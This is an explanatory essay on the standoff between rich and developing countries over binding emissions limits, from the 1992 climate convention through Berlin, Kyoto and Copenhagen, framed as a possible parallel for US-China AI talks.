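# Who accepts binding limits first: the climate standoff from Kyoto to Copenhagen, and whether AI talks repeat it

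## What had rich and poor countries promised before Kyoto?

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is a 1992 treaty in which most of the world's states agreed to act against global warming. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 both build on it. Between 1995 and 2009, the UNFCCC's members were in a standoff. The United States would not accept binding limits on its emissions unless China and other developing countries accepted some too, and the developing countries would not accept any until rich countries had cut their emissions. Each side argued from promises made in 1992 and again in Berlin in 1995. The United States and China now face a comparable choice about limits on artificial intelligence.

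### The 1992 convention and its lists

Governments adopted the convention in May 1992 and opened it for signature a month later at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Its aim, set out in Article 2, is to stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate (United Nations, 1992). Concentration is the stock of gas already in the air, and emissions are the yearly addition to it. Timothy Wirth, the US under secretary of state for global affairs, explained the difference to senators in June 1997 by comparing the atmosphere to a swimming pool, which keeps filling even if the flow from the pipe into it stops growing (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 1997). Holding emissions steady, the most that rich countries had promised for 2000, could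 therefore only be a start.

Two annexes sort the parties. Annex I has 36 entries: the Western industrial countries with Japan and Turkey, the European Economic Community, and eleven former communist states, including Russia, that are moving to a market economy. Annex II is the same list without those eleven, and its members must provide money and technology to poorer countries as well as act on their own emissions. Any party not in Annex I counts as a developing country. When Senator Paul Sarbanes, a Democrat from Maryland, asked Wirth whether these countries had a name of their own, Wirth said they did not and were just known as non-Annex I.

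The treaty set no income or emissions level at which a country would move from one group to the other. Article 4.2(f) provided for a review of the lists by the end of 1998, but a country's place on them could change only with its approval, and Article 4.2(g) left it to developing countries to volunteer for Annex I duties. South Korea, Mexico and Singapore could therefore stay off the lists for as long as they liked. Turkey, by contrast, was on both lists, and its delegate told the 1995 Berlin conference that it was a developing country and would sign only if the others granted it immunities.

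United Nations negotiators had considered a more flexible system, in which each country's commitments would depend on circumstances such as its emissions per person, emissions per unit of economic output, climate and the availability of non-carbon energy. A 1991 draft lists these circumstances in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed. Commitments drafted that way might have changed as a country grew. The final text has only a general phrase about national priorities and circumstances, and the fixed lists determine which commitments apply to which countries.

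The principle behind the lists is "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all states must act on climate change, but not equally or at the same time. Under Article 3.1, developed countries therefore "should take the lead", but the article does not specify how long they should lead or how large their lead must be before others follow. Article 4.1 requires all parties, including China, India and the United States, to produce an inventory of their emissions and a national programme of measures to reduce them. Under Article 4.2, the Annex I countries must also adopt policies that limit emissions and report on the results, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels by the end of the decade.

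Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on how well developed countries carry out theirs on finance and technology transfer. All parties also accept that development and ending poverty come first for poor countries. The condition does not mention emission cuts by rich countries, and it covers duties that developing countries already had, such as inventories and programmes. A government that refused any limit until the United States had cut its emissions was relying on "take the lead" in Article 3.1 and on an argument about fairness, and only loosely on Article 4.7.

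### What makes a limit binding

The 1992 convention is a treaty in force, so its duties to report and to adopt policies are legally binding. The goal of returning emissions to 1990 levels is not binding, because the text states it as an aim. *Global Climate Change Treaty* (Fletcher, 1997), a briefing for the US Congress, found no legally binding targets or timetables in the convention, and Wirth told Sarbanes that the term of art was a "nonbinding aim". When the European Community approved the convention, it likewise described a commitment to take measures "with the aim of" a result, rather than a commitment to achieve it.

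A binding limit is a quantified cap or cut that a state must meet under international law. A treaty can be binding without containing one. To set a binding limit, a treaty the state has joined must attach a number and a date to a word like "shall", so that outsiders can recognise a breach.

A state that overshoots a binding limit has broken the law even if no court hears the case and no other state imposes a penalty. It may also be able to leave the convention, since Article 25 lets a party withdraw after three years, on a year's notice. Wirth disagreed with people who thought a binding limit without enforcement was worth no more than a pledge, a target that a state sets for itself and has no legal duty to meet. He argued that a binding obligation would lead countries to pass domestic laws that compel action, while under a nonbinding aim they would continue to offer only lip service.

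Wirth had evidence that countries had paid only lip service to the nonbinding aim. Of all the Annex I countries, he expected only Germany and Britain to be back at 1990 levels by 2000, and by his account neither had got there through climate policy. Germany had inherited and shut down the dirty industry of the East, and Britain had switched from coal to natural gas. He thought the United States would miss by about 10 per cent. Five months later Fletcher put American emissions at already about 13 per cent above 1990 levels. The nonbinding aim seems to have changed very little. It was still a guess in 1997 that a binding target would have changed more, and Wirth argued for one by analogy with how industry adjusted to the oil shock of 1973.

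### Three demands at Berlin

Article 4.2(d) required the parties to review, at their first conference, whether the Annex I promises were adequate. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, chaired the conference in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995. Developed countries agreed that the promises were inadequate, if only because they ran out in 2000, but did not agree on how much stronger the next ones should be or which other countries should make any.

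Delegates made three different demands, often in much the same words. One, "you first", was that others must accept limits, and start meeting them, before one's own turn comes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995) records that India wanted a protocol with commitments for Annex I countries alone, China thought new commitments for developing countries inappropriate, and Algeria refused them on behalf of the African states. Some rich countries accepted this order. The German delegate argued that nobody could expect commitments from other states until the industrialised countries had agreed to cut emissions.

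"Both together" means that a state will accept a limit if its rivals accept theirs in the same agreement. The limits need not be equal. Australia came close to this position in Berlin when it called for a protocol that did not confine action to one group of countries. New Zealand wanted the developing countries with the largest emissions to join the developed ones in leading the reductions. The US Senate adopted the "both together" demand in 1997.

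The "neither" position is opposition to limits on any country, rich or poor. Saudi Arabia and Iran wanted to delay decisions until the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel, had finished its next assessment. In the United States, the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby for some of the country's biggest companies, pressed Washington to oppose any set targets, according to the encyclopedia entry *Berlin Mandate*.

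An opponent of all limits can borrow either of the other arguments, which makes the talks harder to follow. Kuwait's delegate called a protocol premature while Annex I countries had not met their existing commitments, which sounds like "you first". But at the close he also refused to accept that those commitments were inadequate, which left no further commitments for anyone to take on first. A company that opposes limits at home can likewise insist that China must join while expecting that it won't. A government's statements about its rivals are therefore weak evidence of which demand it is making, and it is more useful to ask what the government would do if the rivals agreed.

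### What the Berlin Mandate ruled out

India made the deal possible. It had opposed negotiations on a protocol before Berlin, but now its delegates drafted the terms for one. The G-77, the bloc in which developing countries and China negotiate together, could not endorse the draft, so India convened a separate meeting without the oil producers. Seventy-two developing countries backed the resulting paper, and the whole conference agreed to work from it. Ministers took over on the last night. Merkel put the developing countries in one room and the members of the OECD, a group of industrialised economies, in another, and went back and forth between them until they reached agreement at six in the morning.

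Delegates adopted the result as the first decision in the UNFCCC's *Action Taken by the Conference of the Parties at Its First Session* and named it the Berlin Mandate at the suggestion of the United States. It launched negotiations on a protocol or another legal instrument, to be finished in 1997, in which Annex I countries would set quantified emissions limits and reductions for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. The process would "not introduce any new commitments" for developing countries, but the mandate reaffirmed their existing duties under Article 4.1.

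That exclusion ruled out both a binding cap for China and any lighter new duty. It also ruled out a plan Germany had suggested before the conference to sort developing countries into categories with different commitments. Other OECD countries had liked the idea that the more industrialised developing countries should take on more, but developing countries had rejected it every time. The exclusion applied only to the negotiation that Berlin started. The mandate did not permanently exempt developing countries or set a date when they would have to accept limits.

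Almost all developing countries wanted the exemption, and the European Union conceded it to get the protocol. The small island states had asked for much more, a 20 per cent cut in rich countries' carbon dioxide by 2005, and Samoa complained that no island delegate had been in the room at the end. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Venezuela entered reservations. *Bumpy ride*, in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, reported that environmentalists called the meeting satisfactory and the oil and coal industry called it a disaster, even though the agreement contained no numerical targets.

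Two years later, Wirth told senators why the Clinton administration had accepted the exemption. They were already lining up against it, so his account may be tidier than the administration's reasoning was at the time. He said developed countries had an obligation under the 1992 treaty to move first and had put most of the excess greenhouse gas into the atmosphere. "We have fouled the nest," he told them. He also made the practical argument that developing countries watched what the United States did, and that an American demand for identical obligations from the start would have produced no agreement.

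The timing suggests a further reason, though this is an inference. In April 1995 the exemption conceded little, because the American delegation had not accepted binding targets. Going into Berlin, it had spoken of "new aims" and generally avoided the word "protocol". It got a text that covered all greenhouse gases and contained no figures. It also got a trial of joint projects, in which one country pays for emission cuts in another, though without the emission credits it had wanted. Washington did not call for legally binding limits until 1996, which Fletcher describes as a reversal of its position. The exemption stayed the same, so it came to excuse countries from much heavier commitments.

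Sarbanes told Wirth he could understand the division between rich and developing countries while the rich countries had only a nonbinding aim, since they could adjust their effort to what others were doing. But he saw no case for keeping the division once the aim became binding. Wirth had argued that developing countries would come to accept limits because climate action was in their own interest, and Sarbanes pointed out that the same interest had failed to move the Annex I countries. Wirth replied that the administration did want every country under binding limits eventually, "say by 2030 or something like that", but he offered no mechanism for getting them there.

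### Was the exemption fair?

Developing countries defended their exemption on three grounds, according to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*: Annex I countries bore the historical responsibility for climate change, poorer countries had to put development and ending poverty first, and they had less money to pay for cuts. The United States had already conceded most of the facts in the preamble to the UNFCCC's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, where all parties noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low, and that developing countries' share of emissions would grow.

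Past emissions matter for physical as well as moral reasons. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of years, as Fletcher explains, so gas from an early steel mill is still warming the planet along with gas from last year's power station. A country's responsibility for today's concentration therefore depends on its whole industrial history.

Wirth told the Senate that developed countries, including the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, accounted for about 60 per cent of global emissions in 1997 and developing countries for about 40. (Senator Craig Thomas of Wyoming put developing countries' share at over half in his written statement, and the two figures cannot both be right.) The United States had 5 per cent of the world's people but produced more than 20 per cent of its emissions, or more than four times the world average per person. China's total was "not far behind".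 Wirth expected it to overtake the United States in the first quarter of the twenty-first century, and Sarbanes suggested 2015. Even then, Wirth claimed, the average Chinese resident would emit less than a fifth as much as the average American. His figure was slightly low, because if the two countries' totals were equal and China had about four and a half times as many people, the share would be a little over a fifth. The gap is large either way, and on the numbers of the 1990s there was a strong case for letting China accept limits later.

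China overtook the United States in about 2006, sooner than Sarbanes had suggested. The comparisons below rank countries by carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, without exact tonnages, but few are close. In 1990 China emitted less in a year than either the United States or the countries of today's European Union, and far less per person than both. By the Copenhagen conference of 2009 its annual emissions were the largest in the world, though its emissions per person were still below the EU's. Its emissions per person have since passed the EU's, and it now emits more in a year than the United States and the EU combined.

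Cumulative emissions change more slowly. The United States has still emitted far more over its history than any other country. China's total is now close to the EU's, and which is larger depends on the starting year and on whether the count includes cleared forests. China's historical emissions per person remain far below those of the United States and the EU.

| Measure | Does it still favour an exemption for China against the United States? | And against the EU? |
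|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions | No | No |
| Annual emissions per person | Yes | No |
| Cumulative emissions | Yes | Barely, if at all |
| Cumulative emissions per person | Yes | Yes |

So a Chinese negotiator can still honestly make a fairness argument to an American, but would find it harder to make to a European. China's argument from poverty has weakened more than any of these comparisons show, because the country is much richer than it was in 1995. India's case has held up far better. Its annual emissions now exceed the EU's, but its emissions per person and its cumulative emissions are both well below those of China, the US and the EU.

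Even in the 1990s, these measures supported a lighter or later limit for developing countries, rather than no limit at all. Sarbanes made the point in 1997 when he said that the treaty distinguished only between countries with obligations and countries without them, and not by degree of obligation. China and India were both exempt from binding limits, and until the Paris Agreement loosened the division, neither could lose that exemption without its own consent, however much its emissions changed.

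## What did the US Senate demand in 1997, and why did Kyoto not meet it?

On 25 July 1997, a few days before delegates met in Bonn to work on the new climate treaty, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 to advise President Clinton not to sign it unless developing countries accepted limits as well. The Byrd-Hagel Resolution takes its name from Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Sixty-five senators from both parties sponsored it for different reasons, and they disagreed about what its key phrase meant.

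### The two tests

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) is a "sense of the Senate" resolution, a formal statement of opinion without the force of law. Clinton was free to sign a treaty against its advice. The resolution mattered because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so in a full Senate, 34 opponents could block one.

The advice set two conditions for any agreement under the 1992 convention, at Kyoto "or thereafter", so it still applied after the Kyoto conference ended.

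Under the first test, the United States should not join a treaty that gave Annex I countries new commitments to limit or reduce their emissions unless it also mandated "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". The word "mandates" ruled out a clause under which countries could volunteer, and "specific" and "scheduled" ruled out a promise to hold more talks. But developing countries only had to "limit or reduce" emissions, so a country's emissions could keep rising if it accepted a limit on the increase. The wording did not require the same percentage from every country.

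It is less clear whether every developing country had to take part. The preamble refers to 129 of them and names China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea. Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat from New Mexico who had declined to sponsor the resolution, pointed out that South Korea and the Gambia were in the same category. He thought it was too simple to demand that the poorest countries act at the same time as the United States.

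The second test was that a treaty must not cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States", so a treaty could fail even if China signed. The resolution set no figure for serious harm and no method of measuring it, so each senator could decide what counted. Three months later, Larry Craig, an Idaho Republican, called the test "a relatively small measurement and threshold" (Congressional Record, 1997).

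The Senate also wanted any treaty to come with a list of the laws needed to carry it out and an analysis of the costs. The administration had no such cost analysis in July 1997. According to Hagel, Janet Yellen, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had just conceded to a House committee that the administration's economic study had failed.

### Hagel, Byrd and Kerry

Hagel, who opened the floor debate (Congressional Record, *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 1997), called the exemption for developing countries a "fatal flaw" because their emissions would keep growing and American industry would move to them. He also thought the science was inconclusive, and he cited an estimate by Charles River Associates, an economic modelling firm, that holding emissions at 1990 levels would take 1 per cent a year off economic growth and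 later 3 per cent. He worried that a UN body might inspect American companies and shut them down. A Chinese promise to limit emissions would have addressed his objection to the exemption, but not most of the others.

Byrd wanted a treaty. He was nearly 80, and he told the Senate that he had seen the climate changing in his lifetime and that the evidence was strong enough to justify acting at once. In June he had told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that his resolution was a "treaty enhancer". As he saw it, rich countries would be plugging holes in one end of a boat while developing countries drilled larger ones in the other.

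Byrd also worried about jobs. Introducing the resolution on 12 June, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997), he warned that factories would leave for countries without limits, and said West Virginia had already seen too much of that. Economists call it leakage when emissions move abroad in this way. A study by the Argonne National Laboratory for the Department of Energy gave the most alarming forecast. It found that if limits raised energy prices only in rich countries, American steel output could fall by 30 per cent and every primary aluminium plant in the country could close by 2010. Byrd himself called these results a worst case.

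His best argument was that China should accept limits before it built the many power stations it was about to build, because building a clean one is cheaper than refitting a dirty one. He thought that if China stayed exempt until it had finished building, it would have little wish to refit them later. He called the Berlin Mandate a "blunder" and said that if a treaty came back exempting developing countries, "count me in on the assassination of the treaty".

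John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, had not sponsored the resolution and wanted some of its wording explained before he voted for it. He agreed with Byrd that countries as large as China and India could not be left to negotiate their part later. He also warned that some of the sponsors did not want any treaty. Kerry's main concern was emissions trading, in which a country that emits less than its limit sells the spare allowance to one that emits more. The United States had used trading between companies to cut sulphur dioxide cheaply. European governments were planning a "bubble" that would let them share one target among themselves, and Kerry wanted American industry to have the same flexibility.

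Byrd agreed that negotiators could explore emissions trading. Hagel said he opposed trading in any form, as well as joint implementation, the kind of joint project being tested since Berlin. The difference mattered for the first test because trading would have made an American limit cheaper and given a poor country something to sell if it accepted a limit of its own. Hagel was demanding limits from developing countries while rejecting one of the few inducements on offer.

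Near the end of the debate, Kerry said he saw nothing in the resolution inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd answered that it was inconsistent and that he had meant it to be. Kerry then corrected himself.

### Identical limits or simultaneous ones

Byrd himself asked whether the Senate insisted on identical emission levels for all parties, and answered, "Certainly not." He told Bingaman and John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, the same. Each country's commitment, he said, should suit its level of industrialisation, and the first steps could be modest and grow stricter over five, seven or ten years. But developing countries had to accept binding targets at Kyoto, and those targets had to take effect at the same time as rich countries' targets. He would not accept a promise to negotiate later.

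Hagel did not ask for identical numbers on 25 July either, and in October he described the test as requiring specific limits from developing countries in the same time period. The sponsors therefore wanted simultaneous limits rather than identical ones, but only Byrd said so plainly. Hagel also complained in his October speech that the administration would not make developing countries "meet the same obligations as the United States", and other senators interpreted the test in their own ways.

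| Senator | What developing countries would have to accept |
|---|---|
| Trent Lott (Republican, majority leader) | The same regulations, at the same time, in the same treaty |
| Mitch McConnell (Republican) | The same emission levels and timetables |
| Robert Byrd (Democrat) | Binding targets that start at the same time, scaled to each country's development |
| John Kerry (Democrat) | A binding commitment by a fixed date, with two, three, five or more extra years to reach a goal if needed |
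| Joseph Lieberman (Democrat) | A commitment to start measured cuts before the period ends, after rich countries have started theirs |

Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, pointed out the problem in his statement. He feared that negotiators would put every country on one timetable but give developing countries targets so lax that they could pollute as before. He voted for the resolution anyway, as did everyone else in the table. A binding ceiling on the growth of China's emissions would have satisfied Byrd and probably Kerry, but McConnell and Lott read the resolution as requiring much more.

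### The forecast for 2015

Senators repeatedly cited the year 2015 in two different forecasts. The resolution's preamble says that emissions from developing countries as a group could pass those of the United States and other OECD countries as early as that year. Byrd and several others said that China alone would pass the United States by then. Frank Murkowski, the Alaska Republican who chaired the energy committee, cited the Energy Information Administration, the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, as the source.

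China took the lead about nine years earlier than that. Byrd also underestimated China's coal use. He expected China to burn 42 per cent of the world's coal in 2015, and it burned about half. The senators had therefore understated their strongest factual point, that a treaty without China would leave out the country where emissions were growing most.

### What American negotiators asked for

On 22 October 1997, Clinton announced that the United States would return its emissions to 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, and that it wanted "meaningful participation" from developing countries. That phrase was much looser than the Senate's wording. In Bonn the same week, the American negotiator Mark Hambley said the plan was consistent with the Berlin Mandate and imposed "no new substantive commitments on developing countries now". Their obligations would follow after Kyoto. The next day, Hagel read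 Hambley's words to the Senate and argued, correctly, that they proved the administration did not intend to meet the first test.

The Senate's demand would have been hard to meet because the United States had accepted the Berlin Mandate. The Kyoto Earth Summit Information Center's *03 Dec 1997 Kyoto Daily Bulletin #3* (1997), published by a conservative American think tank, observed that satisfying the Senate would mean revising or abandoning the mandate. The conference worked by consensus, so the countries that benefited from the mandate could block any change to it.

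According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the G-77 and China used every opportunity in Bonn to avoid anything that could be seen as a new commitment. When the talks resumed in Kyoto, the Bulletin reported, one delegate objected to a proposed "post-Kyoto evolutionary process" and to threats over aid. He argued that Annex I countries had to take the first steps and should take the blame if Kyoto failed. The European Union was willing to consider new commitments for developing countries, but only in the future.

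### New Zealand's proposal

New Zealand sought a compromise. Its delegate said that voters in Annex I countries needed assurance that developing countries would eventually accept binding limits, and he suggested that they do so in a third commitment period. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin report calls his plan "double conditionality". Developing countries would agree early to future limits, but would have to act only if Annex I countries had made progress first. *Kyoto Media Advisory* (1997), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American lobby group hostile to the treaty, says the new limits would start some time after 2012.

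This was a conditional commitment on terms close to those developing countries had always asked for. Rich countries would go first, and if they failed, no other country would have any obligation. Spokesmen for developing countries still rejected it very quickly, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, probably because it required them to commit in 1997 in return for cuts that rich countries had not yet made. Most of those rich countries were also going to miss the aim they had set themselves in 1992. A government that wanted only proof of good faith might have agreed and then held the rich countries to their side. The quick refusal suggests that at least some of these governments wanted to avoid any future limit, though the pressure over aid may have hardened their position.

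New Zealand's plan would have failed the Senate's first condition in any case. It put developing countries' limits in a third period, while the Senate wanted them in the same period as developed countries' limits. Byrd wanted developing countries to begin acting immediately, "not 5 years down the road, not 10 years down the road".

### How the voluntary article disappeared

The draft treaty also contained an article that would have let developing countries voluntarily take on legally binding targets. Negotiators dropped it in the final phase of the talks and argued for years afterwards about what "voluntary" meant, according to a glossary published by NAB, Vanuatu's national advisory board on climate change.

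The details of the last night come from *‘CLIFFHANGER’ KYOTO PROTOCOL APPROVED* (2012), a blog post, which is a weak source for a list of countries. It says that China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia led the opposition to the proposed article, that Russia and the small island states supported it, and that Mexico, South Korea and Argentina supported it with reservations. Raúl Estrada, the Argentine diplomat chairing the talks, ruled that there was no consensus and removed the article.

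China opposed the clause even though it required nothing of China. Once some developing countries had volunteered, the rest would have had to explain why they had not, and donors could have pressed them more easily. South Korea and Mexico also no longer fit the category of developing country, and their departure would have weakened the bloc. These motives are inferred. Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia had a simpler motive, since any new limit anywhere meant less demand for oil.

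The article would not have satisfied the Senate either, because the resolution required a treaty that "mandates" commitments. But the article would have given a willing country a legal way to take on commitments, and within a year two countries wanted to do so.

### The targets

Delegates adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. It bound Annex I countries to cut their combined emissions of six greenhouse gases by at least 5 per cent from 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. Individual targets varied, and developing countries had none.

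| Party | Binding limit for 2008–2012, compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| European Union | 8% below |
| United States | 7% below |
| Japan, Canada | 6% below |
| Russia, Ukraine, New Zealand | Level with 1990 |
| Norway | 1% above |
| Australia | 8% above |
| Iceland | 10% above |

The European Union won the right to meet its 8 per cent cut jointly, and the following June its members divided it so unevenly that Luxembourg had to cut emissions by 28 per cent while Portugal could increase them by 27 per cent. The American negotiators had arrived offering to hold emissions at 1990 levels and left with a 7 per cent cut. Kyoto failed the Senate's first test because it set no new limits for developing countries. The second test was to avoid serious harm to the US economy, and Kyoto's limit on American emissions was stricter than the one Hagel had already called ruinous.

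The United States won emissions trading and a scheme that let rich countries pay for emissions cuts in developing countries and count them towards their own targets. Kerry and Chafee had both asked for such tools. The tools lowered the likely cost of meeting the targets but left developing countries exempt from binding limits.

### Argentina and Kazakhstan offer to join

Vice President Gore said on the day of adoption that the administration would not send the protocol to the Senate until key developing countries took part. The United States signed it on 12 November 1998, against the Senate's advice, but signing alone did not bind the country to its target. Clinton made "meaningful participation" by developing countries his condition for going further, but did not define how many of them would have to accept limits or how strict those limits should be. He never submitted the protocol to the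 Senate.

That November, the parties met in Buenos Aires. Argentina and the United States had wanted voluntary commitments on the agenda, but the conference removed the item after China and others objected. President Carlos Menem of Argentina still announced that his country would accept a target.

His negotiators presented it a year later. Argentina would keep its emissions for 2008 to 2012 between 2 and 10 per cent below the level it expected without new policies. Allowed emissions would rise with the square root of national output. If the economy grew by 21 per cent, emissions could grow by 10 per cent, since the square root of 1.21 is 1.1. The cap would tighten after a poor harvest or in a recession and loosen in a boom, which made the offer safer for a country that could not predict its growth. The offer was also close to what Byrd had described in 1997, a binding commitment scaled to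 a country's development.

But under the protocol, only countries that joined Annex I could take a target, and Argentina wanted to remain a developing country. The deleted article would have let it take a target without joining. Other developing countries would not support a new way to do this, and after Menem left office in December 1999, his successor did not pursue the offer.

Kazakhstan was prepared to join Annex I. Its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy, so it could expect spare allowances to sell. In 1999 it asked the other parties to add it to Annex I, and in 2001 they agreed to treat it as an Annex I country under the protocol once it ratified. It did not ratify until 2009 and never had a target for the first commitment period, but a 2012 amendment listed one for the second.

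Both offers were genuine, but neither came from a country whose emissions worried the Senate. Even if the parties had accepted them at once, China and India would still have had no limits. The offers show that some developing countries did not want to keep the exemption, and that the rules adopted at Kyoto made it hard to give up.

### Bush's rejection and entry into force

President George W. Bush announced his opposition to Kyoto in a letter of 13 March 2001 to Hagel, Craig, Jesse Helms and Pat Roberts, four Republican senators who had voted for the resolution. He objected that the protocol exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and that it would seriously harm the American economy. These objections match the Senate's two tests. He also cited the vote of 95 to 0.

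In the same letter, Bush abandoned a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from American power stations. He rejected this domestic limit mainly on cost, arguing that it would push utilities from coal to natural gas and raise the price of electricity.

The protocol could still come into force without the United States. Article 25 required ratification by at least 55 parties, including Annex I countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. China was not in Annex I, so its ratification counted towards the number of parties but not the percentage. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent and Russia for 17.4 per cent. If both stayed out, the remaining countries could reach only 46.5 per cent, so the American withdrawal gave Russia a veto.

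Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005. The threshold for entry into force was low enough that the United States could not block the treaty alone. If it had been 65 per cent, the US rejection in 2001 would have kept the protocol from taking effect.

### Did the resolution kill Kyoto in the United States?

There is a good case that the Senate's 1997 resolution helped keep the United States out of Kyoto. Clinton knew from the vote that a treaty built on the Berlin Mandate would fail, and he kept the protocol from the Senate for three years. Bush then used the vote to present his decision to reject Kyoto as a national consensus. Without the resolution, the Clinton administration could at least have argued that the Senate was undecided, and it might have spent those years looking for votes.

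The other reading is that the resolution only recorded an opposition that would have blocked any treaty with real costs. This fits the position of James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who supported the resolution but told the Senate that he would oppose ratification whatever happened. Roberts said the resolution put the Senate on record against "any U.N.-sponsored, legally binding greenhouse treaty", but the text does not say that. He also put into the record a 1996 letter in which 18 farming and food organisations asked Clinton to withdraw his support for binding caps until there was a stronger scientific consensus. The exemption for developing countries was only one of their complaints.

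American opposition to the cost of climate policy also predated the argument about China. In 1993 Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, which passed the House but failed in the Senate, even though his own party controlled it. Ten years later the Senate voted 55 to 43 against a bill by John McCain and Lieberman to cap domestic emissions. Businesses also lobbied against mandatory measures. At Kyoto, the International Chamber of Commerce had a delegation of more than a hundred, led by a Texaco executive, and *The Carbon War* (Leggett, 2000) reports that its position paper promoted voluntary action as the best course.

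One way to choose between the readings is to ask whether the Senate would have ratified the treaty if China had come to Kyoto with a binding ceiling somewhat above its emissions at the time. Byrd would have had what he asked for, and Kerry, Lieberman and Chafee would probably have voted in favor. Inhofe would have voted against. Hagel, Craig, Kyl, Roberts and Lott had all raised objections to the science or the cost that a Chinese ceiling would not have resolved. That makes six likely opponents from the debate alone, in which dozens of senators never spoke, and 34 were enough to block the treaty. There is no proof in the record of another 28 votes against it, but given what happened to the energy tax and the McCain-Lieberman bill, it is hard to see where the 67 votes for ratification would have come from.

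The second reading is therefore stronger, but it understates how much the resolution constrained the treaty's supporters. Kerry and Lieberman could have fought for Kyoto on its merits if they had not already voted for a condition that it plainly failed to meet. Because the vote was unanimous, foreign governments could not reliably tell how many senators would have accepted a limit alongside China and how many would have rejected any limit. China never made an offer that would have forced the senators to reveal this.

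## Who refused what at Copenhagen?

The Kyoto limits ran only to 2012, and governments had set a December 2009 conference in Copenhagen as the deadline for agreeing on what would follow. About 115 heads of state and government came. China had become the world's largest emitter, and the United States, now under President Barack Obama, was again willing to propose a target for its own emissions. After two weeks, the leaders of five countries, including the United States and China, finished a three-page text that set no binding limit for anyone.

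### Two negotiations, one without the United States

Kyoto's members had to start work on a second round of Annex I limits at least seven years before the first round ended, so they opened talks in Montreal in 2005. The United States had never ratified the protocol, so these talks could not bind it. In Bali in December 2007, the members of the 1992 convention, including the United States, opened another negotiation. Its terms, the Bali Action Plan, covered a long-term goal for world emissions, national action to limit them, adaptation to a warmer climate, technology and finance. Both negotiations were due to end at Copenhagen.

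The Bali plan kept the Berlin Mandate's division between developed and developing countries but softened it. UNFCCC's *The Bali Action Plan at a glance* lists "Developed country commitments" and "Developing country NAMAs" as separate items. A NAMA, or nationally appropriate mitigation action, is a measure against emissions that a country chooses for itself. The full wording for developed countries was "commitments or actions", so the United States could offer something less than a binding limit. Developing countries had agreed to negotiate about their own emissions, which the Berlin Mandate had kept off the agenda.

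Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) records that Sudan's delegate, speaking for the G-77 and China, told the conference they wanted each negotiation to produce its own agreement. Lesotho's delegate, speaking for the least developed countries, called Kyoto the only instrument in place for coordinating cuts. If the two negotiations had merged, rich countries that had ratified Kyoto could have exchanged a binding limit for whatever looser terms the Americans would accept. A single text would also have put the duties of rich and poor countries side by side, making it harder for poor countries to resist pressure to make those duties alike.

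Rich countries answered, reasonably, that Kyoto limited neither of the two largest emitters, so a European or Japanese government that accepted a second round of limits would be restraining itself while the United States and China did not. They wanted to discuss numbers only in a negotiation that included both. Developing countries asked for figures and developed countries asked who else would accept any, so the Kyoto talks made little progress in 2009.

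On 14 December the African countries and the least developed countries, backed by the rest of the G-77, called for a halt to everything except the talks on rich countries' next Kyoto limits. They were protesting that ministers had discussed only the other negotiation. Some delegates called it a walk-out. One developed-country negotiator complained that the G-77 did nothing but block progress on procedural grounds.

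Tuvalu, a Pacific state that lies mostly within a metre of sea level, wanted both a stronger Kyoto Protocol and a second binding protocol. It was one of five countries that had formally proposed new protocols, along with Australia, Costa Rica, Japan and the United States. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed any new protocol and an open working group to discuss one. Tuvalu got the session suspended over their refusal. Copsey writes in *Briefing* that China objected because Tuvalu's targets would have required Chinese emissions to peak very soon. The bloc that had held together since Berlin was splitting between its largest emitters and the countries most exposed to sea-level rise.

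Malta, which had joined the European Union in 2004, asked to join Annex I, and the conference agreed. A country could still choose to give up its exemption.

### What the main parties offered

Most of the offers were public before the leaders arrived. All the figures below are for 2020.

| Party | Offered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 17% below 2005, subject to a law Congress had not passed | Any figure stricter than the one before the Senate |
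| China | Carbon intensity 40–45% below 2005 | A cap, even after 2020; a year for its emissions to peak; compulsory outside checks on measures it paid for itself |
| India | Carbon intensity 20–25% below 2005 | A new protocol; a figure for emerging economies |
| European Union | 20% below 1990, or 30% if others made comparable efforts | A second Kyoto round with no wider agreement |
| Small island states | Support for binding limits on all major emitters | A purely political outcome, although most of them accepted one in the end |

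The American offer of a 17 per cent cut looks larger than it was because it was measured from 2005. US emissions had grown by about a sixth between 1990 and 2005, so the cut would have brought them only 3 or 4 per cent below the 1990 level. At Kyoto, the Clinton administration had agreed to 7 per cent below 1990 by about 2010. Obama's target was therefore weaker than Clinton's and had a later deadline.

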